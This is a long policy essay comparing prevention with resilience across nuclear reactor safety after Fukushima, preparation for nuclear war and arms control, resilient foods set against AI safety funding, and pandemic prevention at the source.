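On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down as planned, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators, many of the batteries, and the switchgear that distributed the generators' power.

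Adding generators in the same basements would have achieved almost nothing, because the same flood could disable them all. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood higher up and used air for cooling instead of seawater, and it kept Units 5 and 6 safe. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre but stood on higher ground, also avoided core damage.

At Units 1 to 3, Level 1 had failed because of the flood defences, and the flood then disabled most of Level 3. Workers improvised at Level 4 with car batteries and fire engines. They struggled to vent the containments without power in high radiation, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the buildings. All three cores melted and their containments leaked. Siu and colleagues have compiled the timings of the three accidents, with iodine releases in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity:

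| Accident | Iodine-131 released | Hours until core damage | Hours until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| Chernobyl | 1,200,000 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Fukushima, Unit 1 | 130,000 (all units) | 4 | 15 |
| Fukushima, Unit 2 | | 77 | 109 |
| Fukushima, Unit 3 | | 42 | 66 |

The containments at Fukushima failed, but they delayed the releases until 11 to 32 hours after core damage began. The first evacuation order came six hours into the accident, nine hours before the first release. A containment that eventually fails can still be useful if authorities use the delay to evacuate people.

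The Fukushima accident could have been prevented. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not strengthened the site by 2011. Most of the reforms that followed were nevertheless based on the assumption that some future hazard would again exceed what designers had planned for.

American plants adopted a programme called FLEX, under which they keep portable pumps, generators and hoses in protected places away from the main safety systems. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more within about 24 hours. The equipment is useful whatever caused the power to fail, so it is closer to Wildavsky's general resources than a sea wall is. It still has to survive the hazard, but in 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two against requiring all plants to protect it from the larger floods and earthquakes identified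 as possible in newer studies.

France created a rapid-response force, FARN, with about 300 trained staff at four bases. It can bring pumps, power supplies and people to any French nuclear plant within a day. French plants also received extra diesel generators that can withstand more extreme earthquakes and floods. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017), written by employees of the French operator EDF, argues that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. That is a fair reading if the levels of defence are independent, but at Fukushima they were not.

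Venting shows how hard it can be to justify resilience before an accident. Opening a vent releases pressure that could otherwise burst the containment. In the 1980s, some Mark I plants would have vented through sheet-metal ducts. The NRC recognised that these ducts would break under the pressure of a severe accident and spill radioactive gas into the reactor building. In 1989 it offered to approve stronger pipes for any owner who proposed them, and said it would analyse whether to require them at the other plants. It ordered reliable vents at all Mark I and Mark II plants only after Fukushima, and in 2013 it required them to work even after core damage.

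The NRC did not require filters on these vents, although French, German and Swedish plants had installed them after Chernobyl. In its evaluation, the NRC assumed that filtered venting would cut the radioactive material released by a factor of 10 or 1,000, depending on the route the gas took. But none of the earlier plant-by-plant studies had found filters worth their cost. When core damage is estimated to be very unlikely, the expected benefit of anything that helps only afterwards is small. A vent also does not help if molten fuel melts through the containment's steel wall. Preventing that requires water on the containment floor, so the two measures work best together.

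### Harm from the evacuation

More than 150,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident. Over 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after the first evacuation, some after long bus journeys without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, from causes such as interrupted treatment, exhaustion and suicide. That total also includes people who fled the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of them.

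The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and does not expect a detectable rise in cancer. The people who left would have received higher doses if they had stayed, so these figures do not prove that the evacuation did more harm than good.

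Waddington, Thomas and colleagues tried to make that comparison in 2017. They estimated how much life expectancy people gained by moving away, and the most it would be reasonable to spend on that gain, given how people trade income against longer life. The J-value is the actual cost divided by this maximum, so a value above 1 means the relocation cost too much. By this test, the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima was not justified. After Chernobyl the authorities moved about 335,000 people, and relocation was justified for only 9 to 22 per cent of them.

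The study is limited to long-term relocation and offers little guidance on whether to clear the area in the first days, when nobody knew how much worse the accident would become. It also relies on doses that scientists worked out later, and at Fukushima the wind had carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. Life expectancy leaves out other things that matter to people, such as fear for their children, which would count in favour of moving, and the loss of a community, which would count against it.

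Evidence from nursing homes suggests that preparing for an evacuation matters a great deal. Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed residents evacuated from five homes near the Fukushima Daiichi plant and found that their death rate was 2.7 times as high as before the accident. The rate nearly tripled at one home but did not rise at another. The distance travelled made no clear difference, and the researchers pointed to differences in care during and after the move. An emergency plan that lets frail people shelter until staff, vehicles and a suitable destination are ready could therefore save lives, even if it exposes them to slightly more radiation.

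### Predicted and observed accident rates

Risk studies of American reactors predict between one core damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years and one in 10,000, depending on the plant, with a median of about one in 20,000. Siu and colleagues collect estimates based on actual accidents worldwide, which are higher, ranging from one in 10,000 to one in 500. One of these estimates is based on six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, or about one in 2,600: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the three at Fukushima, and a partial meltdown at Fermi 1, an early reactor in Michigan.

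If every reactor had matched the median risk predicted for American plants, 15,400 reactor-years would have produced 0.8 accidents on average. There were four, even counting Fukushima as a single event, and the chance of four or more would have been below 1 per cent. Siu and colleagues reply that nobody should expect the predicted and actual numbers to match, because predicted risks differ by more than a factor of ten even among American plants, and operators have made many improvements since the accidents. Chernobyl also had a design that no American power plant shares. Their reply is less convincing for Fukushima, whose reactors and containments were of American design.

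The American record alone is not enough to determine whether the prediction was right. Commercial light-water reactors, the usual type in the United States, have had one core damage accident there in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the predicted median rate were correct, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would have been roughly one in six. The record is therefore compatible with the prediction, but also with a rate several times higher.

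The predictions also exclude sabotage, and their uncertainty ranges usually cover errors in the numbers that analysts put into a model but not errors in the model itself. When the NRC evaluated vents, it treated each reactor separately and ignored accidents at several units at once, although it was responding to the multi-unit accident at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between prediction and experience should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. Taken at face value, the American predictions still imply about a 5 per cent chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the country over ten years.

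### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors and required the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. Trump argued in the order that overregulation had stifled the industry. The government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two approved since then had entered commercial operation. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear plant operator, complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

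The first large result was Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that the NRC finalised in March 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives numerical risk assessment a central role in classifying safety equipment and emergency planning. It also drops an explicit requirement to keep public radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relies instead on the NRC's general radiation standards.

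Another rule lets applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters called the older routes slow and expensive. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that classified data and different risk thresholds would weaken independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews and that safety standards would not change. But NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff. Those losses could overload the remaining reviewers and cause them to miss problems, even if their reviews are formally independent.

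Emergency planning had begun to change earlier. Large American reactors have an emergency planning zone of about 10 miles, within which authorities prepare for evacuation and sheltering. Morgan Lewis' *From Prescriptive To Performance-Based* describes a 2022 proposal by NRC staff to let operators of small and advanced reactors set the size of this zone according to the harm an accident could do. Under the rule, which the NRC adopted in 2023, the zone can end at the plant's fence if the calculated radiation doses are low enough.

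Two changes in 2026 reduced outside scrutiny of such plans. Since April, exemptions from emergency-planning requirements have generally not needed an environmental assessment, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026), although the requirements stayed the same. In November the NRC published a rule that would limit the work of its independent safety advisers and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), exclude off-site emergency preparedness from their reviews. The NRC's notice describes such preparedness as unrelated or merely tangential to a plant's safety.

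There is a good case for smaller emergency planning zones around small reactors. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, and the IAEA says the number and strength of defences should depend on how much material there is and how easily it could spread. The deaths after Fukushima also show that planning to move more people than necessary can do harm. Slow licensing also does harm if it keeps coal plants running.

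The argument against this is that the size of the emergency zone will depend on calculations for designs with little or no operating history. Those calculations are subject to the same gaps in knowledge that led Taylor to ask for a strong containment even where core damage seemed very unlikely. If an analyst overlooks a common cause of failure, the estimate of core damage will be too low and the emergency zone may be too small, so one mistake can weaken both prevention and resilience.

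## Should countries prepare to survive a nuclear war?

When a country prepares to survive a nuclear war, a rival state may respond in ways that make the war more likely, whereas a reactor does not respond to stronger containment. Ehrlich and Becker's model leaves out the rival's response because it treats a disaster as something like a flood or a fire.

If the hazard event is the first launch of nuclear weapons in a war, then deterrence, arms control and nonproliferation are prevention, while shelters, missile defences and food reserves are resilience. Deterrence means threatening to retaliate so heavily that nobody attacks. Arms control means that states with nuclear weapons agree to limit them, and nonproliferation means keeping more states from getting them.

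### How a defence can make war more likely

Deterrence works only if a state could still retaliate after the other side had struck first. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. If A attacks, it must expect 100 warheads in return, which is enough to deter it. Now suppose A builds a defence that can stop 80 warheads. It is nearly useless against an all-out first strike by B, since 920 warheads would still arrive. The defence helps A most if A strikes first, because B would then have only 100 warheads left to fire, and only 20 of them would arrive.

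B's leaders have to plan for a war even if they don't think A wants one. To be sure of landing 100 warheads again, B needs 180 to survive a first strike, which means starting with 1,800. A's ability to stop 80 warheads therefore gives B a reason to build 800 more. B could instead prepare to launch its missiles as soon as its radars report an attack, but that makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In a crisis, B might even strike first, because it could lose any weapons it held back. A knows this, so it also has a reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

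A's defence therefore reduces the damage from a given attack but may make an attack more likely. The reduction may also be temporary, because if B expands to 1,800 warheads, 1,720 of them would land on A in an all-out attack, compared with 1,000 before A built its defence.

The American defence secretary Robert McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin thought it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon, but the Soviet government agreed to limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one site. The treaty also banned defence of a country's whole territory and interceptors based in space. The United States used its site to protect missile silos in North Dakota. This fits the argument, because protecting a state's retaliatory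 weapons makes a first strike less attractive to its rival and leaves the rival's own deterrent intact.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. One reason the United States put several warheads on each missile was to overwhelm Soviet defences. But both arsenals kept growing for years under the treaty. After the United States withdrew from it in 2002, both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade defences and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Rivals seem to respond to defences, but sometimes only after many years, and they also build weapons for other reasons.

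### Kahn's case for civil defence

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known case for preparing to survive in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He thought a nuclear war could start by accident or miscalculation however good deterrence was, and that some outcomes would be much worse than others. He estimated that the American economy would take about one year to recover if 2 million people died, ten years if 20 million died, and a century if 160 million died. He argued that fallout shelters, radiation meters and stocks of essential goods could make the difference between these outcomes, and that it was irresponsible to neglect them just because every outcome was terrible.

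Kahn's recovery times were rough guesses, made more than twenty years before scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world. If that happened, people who had spent a few weeks in shelters to escape fallout would still need food for the next several years.

Kahn also argued that civil defence would make America's nuclear threat more credible. The United States had promised to defend western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and he doubted that anyone would believe this promise if keeping it meant losing every American city. He accepted the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, that a state which can protect itself is freer to strike first, but saw this as an advantage. He and the treaty's supporters disagreed about whether war was more likely to start because nobody believed a threat or because a state feared that its rival was about to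 attack.

A shelter's effect on deterrence depends on whether the country that builds it has nuclear weapons. Switzerland has shelter places for its entire population, but this has not alarmed other countries because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons to launch while its people shelter from retaliation.

### The case for Golden Dome

The present American missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, began with an order that President Trump signed in January 2025. According to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), it is meant to protect against a range of missiles and drones by connecting existing sensors and weapons and adding new interceptors in space. Supporters say the United States faces more kinds of missile, held by more states, than it did in 1972, and that deterrence may fail against a desperate leader or an accidental launch. They also think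 even an imperfect defence would discourage small attacks meant to coerce, because the attacker could not count on hitting its target. Trump's order also aims to protect the American ability to retaliate, a goal that even supporters of the ABM Treaty could accept.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan cost estimates, calculated that a system meeting the order's requirements would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Russian news agency Prime, in *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026), reports that this design has 7,800 satellites, which account for $720 billion of the cost, and could stop ten intercontinental missiles launched at once. That is 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile. The design needs so many satellites because they circle the Earth, and only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any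 moment. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed in 1985 that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. If the satellite costs rise in proportion to the number of missiles, the CBO's design fails that test by a wide margin.

The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the CBO estimated the cost of a different system from the one he is building. David Mosher of the CBO agrees that his estimate was for the system described in the order, not the Pentagon's plan, which he has not seen. At a Senate hearing described in MeriTalk's *Sen King*, the former defence official David Trachtenberg recommended building the system in stages, and the analyst Thomas Karako suggested starting with the military's existing list of priority sites. The expected completion date has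 slipped by seven years to 2035.

A defence against ten missiles might well stop a North Korean attack, but it would not stop a Russian retaliation. China is the difficult case because it has far fewer warheads than Russia, and only some would survive a first strike, so even a modest defence might stop a large share of those left. Secrecy about how large Golden Dome will be makes this worse, because it gives Chinese planners reason to prepare for a large system. Common Dreams' *'Trillion-Dollar Scam': Lawmakers Demand Halt to Trump's Golden Dome Boondoggle* reports that ten Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon in June 2026 how it expected China and Russia to respond. They also argued that by the CBO's figures even a $3 trillion system could not deal with hundreds of missiles. But China was already expanding its arsenal before Trump announced Golden Dome, so the programme cannot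 be the original cause of that expansion.

### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could also inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if both sides kept to it, that period ended in August.

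*Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States have neither an arms-control agreement nor negotiations towards one. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings survive, but none limits arsenals. Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a year, but the American government was not interested because it does not want to restrict itself while China expands its arsenal. Russia wants British and French weapons considered as well, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

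Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed the problem in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but reached no concrete agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised further dialogue on nuclear risks, and that Xi proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China wants them to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. A crisis line would be useful even without limits, because it would reduce the risk of the accidental war that worried Kahn.

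### Enriched uranium and plutonium

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make, which gives nonproliferation an unusual advantage. The design is a smaller obstacle. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information, and within about three years they produced a credible one.

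Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. Reaching the 4 per cent typical of reactor fuel means removing roughly 825 of the 1,000 atoms. Removing another 140 gives 20 per cent, and 27 more give the 90 per cent typical of weapons. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel is therefore most of the work of enriching it for a weapon. Plutonium forms in reactors, but a country has to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can sometimes detect. There is no obvious equivalent obstacle for an AI model once its developer has published it.

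In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The treaty is only part of the reason more countries don't have the bomb. Many never wanted it, others relied on American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure.

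The controls have also failed at times. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Enforcement has sometimes been far more destructive than inspections. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war that followed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants in Iran, which had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear programme was still on the diplomatic agenda in November 2026, when there was also a war in Iran, with attacks on shipping routes in the Strait of Hormuz.

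### Famine after a nuclear war

Food is the best candidate for resilience that doesn't threaten any country's deterrent. Methods of growing food in a cold, dark climate do not shield anyone from retaliation, and every country can use them. A nuclear power that stockpiled several years' worth of grain, however, might appear to be preparing for war.

The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people might starve. They started from six amounts of soot that burning cities might send into the upper atmosphere, ranging from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and crop and fishery models to estimate the effect on food. They assumed that international trade would stop and people would eat all stored food in the first year. In the version shown here, half of the grain normally fed to livestock goes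 to people. The last column shows how many people would be without food by the end of the second year if everyone else got just enough to live on.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, while the largest involves the United States, Russia and several other countries. In the largest war, crop production falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Far more people die of hunger than in the explosions, and many of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war.

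The assumption about trade matters a great deal. By the same method, stopping all trade without any war would leave about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the figure for the smallest war, in which the extra grain from livestock feed more than makes up for the lost harvests worldwide. The researchers found that if countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops meant for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million.

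Xia and colleagues left out changes in farming and new sources of food, which later studies have examined. Shi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the largest amount of soot would cut maize production by about 80 per cent, and that switching to faster-maturing varieties could raise yields by about 10 per cent compared with not adapting. The right seeds would have to be stored beforehand. Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that seaweed farms could supply about 15 per cent of the food people now eat after 9 to 14 months of rapid expansion. Rivers and colleagues (2024) found that a combination of rationing, relocated crops, simple greenhouses, seaweed and sugar made from wood could in principle feed the world even with the largest amount of soot, if trade continued. That would require governments and the people running ports and factories to cooperate on a huge scale just after a war that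 had destroyed many of the richest cities.

### Is nuclear winter real?

All these estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay up for years, since rain soon washes out smoke at lower altitudes. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 warheads and found that little soot would rise that high and the climate would hardly change. Scientists who had predicted severe cooling replied that the district used in the simulation contained too little to burn. A Livermore group found in 2020 that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel, and dense cities contain more of it. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every step, from the number of weapons to the height of the smoke.

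Evidence from real fires has not settled the question. Smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 mostly stayed low. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and it rose higher. But that smoke contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war above. The largest scenario also uses more warheads than the 3,100 that the United States and Russia could together deploy under New START's counting rules.

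Preparation can still be worthwhile despite doubts this large. Even if the estimate for the largest war had only a one in ten chance of being right, the expected famine deaths in such a war would be about 530 million, more than the direct deaths. Some preparations would also help after a large volcanic eruption.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared this kind of preparation with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do every task at least as well as people. They measured both by how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would preserve. Because nobody knows the inputs, they gave each one a range and had a computer draw values from these ranges up to 32,000 times. They ran the model with two sets of inputs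 for food, one drawing on a survey of researchers and the other chosen by Anders Sandberg, one of the four authors. The averages were roughly these:

| Input | Survey-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
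| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |

Multiplying the averages suggests that preparation would preserve about 1.5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential in the survey-based version and 0.5 per cent in Sandberg's. For AI, the estimated risk of losing that potential is between about 4 and 8 per cent, depending on the method. The analysis assumes that the field will have about 500 safety researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, and that doubling the work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes.

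In the survey-based version, the next dollar had a 98 per cent chance of doing more good if spent on resilient foods, and the hundred-millionth dollar had an 84 per cent chance. With Sandberg's inputs, the chances were 99 and 93 per cent. Most of the advantage comes from how little has been spent on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated direct spending at less than $1 million, while the American nuclear security agency was to receive $2 billion for nonproliferation in 2021 alone. They also allowed for the moral hazard that a food plan might make governments less afraid of nuclear war, but judged that it would cancel only a few per cent of the benefit.

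The inputs are weak. Only 8 of the 32 researchers invited to the survey answered it, and four of those were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. A reviewer in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* said Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, although the authors replied that he had not seen the other inputs. The same reviewer found it absurd that some $86 million could avert so much of the harm from a nuclear war, and noted that the model assumes food distribution would survive. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low.

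The assumption about AI research matters just as much. In the survey-based version, the average return on the hundred-millionth dollar was six times as high for food as for AI safety. That advantage would disappear if doubling AI safety work averted 30 per cent of bad outcomes instead of 3, though 30 per cent is outside the range that Denkenberger and colleagues considered. For the next dollar the ratio was 400 to 1, so food would still have a much higher return even under that assumption. The case for spending the first few million dollars on resilient foods is therefore much stronger than the case for spending the whole $100 million before funding more AI safety research. Denkenberger and colleagues told their reviewers that they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods and had not meant to argue for taking it from AI safety.

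## Should natural outbreaks be stopped at the source or met with preparation?

Most new human diseases come from animals. A virus circulates among bats, birds or rodents, sometimes passes through a farm animal, and then infects a person, a step known as spillover. The virus usually doesn't spread any further. *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (Dobson, Pimm and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in rural Yunnan, in southern China, where 3 per cent of people had antibodies against viruses similar to those behind SARS and COVID-19. These people had evidently caught such a virus without starting an epidemic. But a virus that spreads well between people can cause a local outbreak, then an epidemic and then a pandemic.

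With an outbreak among people as the hazard event, the measures along this path divide as follows:

| Stage | Measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Virus circulates in wild animals | Less deforestation, limits on the wildlife trade | Prevention |
| Animals expose people to the virus | Farm controls, testing of livestock, gloves and masks for traders | Prevention |
| First people fall ill | Hospital surveillance, isolation, contact tracing, protective equipment for nurses | Resilience |
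| Epidemic or pandemic | Distancing, treatments, vaccines | Resilience |

Nipah virus, which kills about 70 per cent of the patients found in Bangladesh, has prompted efforts both to stop outbreaks at the source and to prepare for them. In Malaysia in 1998, bats feeding on mango trees around a large pig farm infected the pigs, which then infected people. The authorities culled about a million pigs, and Malaysia had no further outbreak in the next 25 years. In Bangladesh, bats contaminate the palm sap that people collect to drink, so a prevention programme covered the collection points with bamboo skirts. A separate hospital surveillance project there cost $200,000 a year and tripled the number of spillovers that doctors detected.

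### Why early action matters

Suppose one person catches a new virus, total cases double every four days, and health workers need to trace ten contacts for each patient.

| Day | Cases | Contacts to trace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 320 |
| 40 | 1,024 | About 10,000 |
| 60 | 32,768 | About 330,000 |
| 80 | About 1 million | About 10 million |

The number of people to trace quadruples with every eight days of delay, so a team that can trace 1,000 people has plenty of capacity on day 20 but runs out about a week later.

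Early action can help even if it only slows the virus. If measures taken on day 20 lengthen the doubling time from four days to eight, the millionth case comes around day 140 instead of day 80. That gives hospitals and vaccine developers two more months.

Prevention acts before cases start doubling, but it has to cover thousands of farms, markets and forest edges, and most of the viruses it stops would have caused no epidemic anyway. Health workers responding to an outbreak can concentrate on the place where people are ill, but only if they find it in time. HIV, for example, probably spread for decades before anyone identified it.

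### What prevention would cost

Dobson and colleagues put the cost of six measures at a total of $22 to $31 billion a year. They calculated how much the measures would need to lower the risk of a pandemic to pay for themselves, but did not estimate how much they would lower it. They assumed that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 1 per cent chance each year and would do $11.5 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then $115 billion a year, so spending $30.7 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 27 per cent. Under their other assumptions, the required reduction ranged from 12 to 76 per cent.

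The six measures differ so much in cost that it is better to judge them separately. The last column shows each cost divided by the expected loss of $115 billion.

| Measure | Cost per year | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown viruses and reducing spillover | $0.12–0.34 billion | 0.1–0.3% |
| Early detection and control | $0.22–0.28 billion | 0.2% |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | $0.25–0.75 billion | 0.2–0.7% |
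| Farm controls | $0.48–0.85 billion | 0.4–0.7% |
| Halving deforestation | $1.5–9.6 billion | 1.3–8.3% |
| Ending China's trade in wild meat | $19.4 billion | 17% |

The first four measures would be worth funding even if they did little to prevent pandemics. Dobson and colleagues value the reduction in carbon emissions from halving deforestation at $4.3 billion a year, which would cover the low estimate of its cost even if it prevented no pandemics.

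The $19.4 billion for China is close to the whole value of its wildlife-farming industry. That probably overstates the lasting cost, since people who leave the industry can produce something else. China already took much of this step in February 2020, when it banned eating most land-based wild animals, although people can still trade them for fur, medicine, pets and research. The other five measures together would break even if they lowered the risk by 2 to 10 per cent.

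Dobson and colleagues estimated the damage early in the pandemic, and their figure was probably too low. It included about 590,000 deaths, each valued at $10 million. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there were about 18 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, by December 2021. However, $10 million per life is a rich country's figure. An analysis described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* uses a world average of $1.3 million. Even at that value, 18 million deaths come to $23 trillion, about four times what Dobson and colleagues allowed for deaths.

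### Would the measures work?

Nobody has measured how much any of these measures lowers the risk of a pandemic, and pandemics are too rare for a direct test. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, argue that the indirect evidence is weaker than advocates suggest. Dobson and colleagues wrote that two new viruses a year had spilled over into people for a century, but the study they cited dated each virus by when scientists discovered it. Many of those viruses may have infected people long before better tests made it possible to detect them.

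Deforestation is also less consistently linked to disease than Dobson and colleagues implied. Bell and colleagues cite a review of 305 articles on land-use change, of which 57 per cent found more infectious disease, 10 per cent found less, and 30 per cent found that the effect varied. In the Amazon, clearing forest can increase malaria among the workers at first, then reduce it once farmland has replaced the mosquitoes' habitat. The bats that brought Nipah to Malaysia fly long distances, so protecting the nearest forest might not have kept them away from the mango trees.

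Some of this criticism goes too far. Bell and colleagues describe the whole $22 to $31 billion as money for reducing deforestation, which accounts for less than a third of it. They also cite an estimate that a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs about once every 129 years, which is within the 100-to-200-year range that Dobson and colleagues used. Their argument about COVID-19 is stronger. If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, as they think possible, controls on wildlife would not have prevented it.

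Another problem is influenza, which usually reaches people through poultry or pigs. It caused four of the seven deadliest new viral outbreaks since 1918 listed in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics* (Bernstein, Ando and colleagues, 2022). Farm controls are the obvious measure against it, but Dobson's upper estimate includes less than a tenth as much spending on them as on forests.

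Bernstein and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tried to avoid relying on a single pandemic. They fitted a statistical distribution to the deaths from every new animal virus since 1918 that had killed at least ten people, adjusted to today's population. The average was 3.3 million deaths a year, or 0.4 million without the 1918 influenza.

A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 would kill about 213 million people today. Bell and colleagues cite two estimates of how often one would occur: every 292 years or every 877 years. At those rates, such pandemics would kill an average of about 730,000 or 240,000 people a year, much less than the 2.9 million that the 1918 pandemic adds to Bernstein's average. Doctors can also now treat the bacterial infections that killed many of the victims in 1918.

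Bernstein and colleagues valued a life at between $107,000 and $6.4 million, depending on a country's wealth. Their proposals would cost $20 billion a year, according to E&E News. Excluding the 1918 flu pandemic, the yearly deaths are worth about $40 billion at the lowest value, so the proposals would have to prevent half of them to break even. At the highest value, preventing less than 1 per cent would be enough.

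They also added $212 billion a year in lost income. This figure is doubtful because they multiplied the average loss from a pandemic by the yearly number of outbreaks of any size, including one that killed ten people.

Peter Daszak co-wrote both papers. His organisation had received money from PREDICT, an American programme that looked for animal viruses in 31 countries. He was also on the board of a project to catalogue unknown viruses, and the estimates include that project's budget. He disclosed these interests in the first paper, and they do not make the numbers wrong, but independent estimates of what such work prevents would be valuable.

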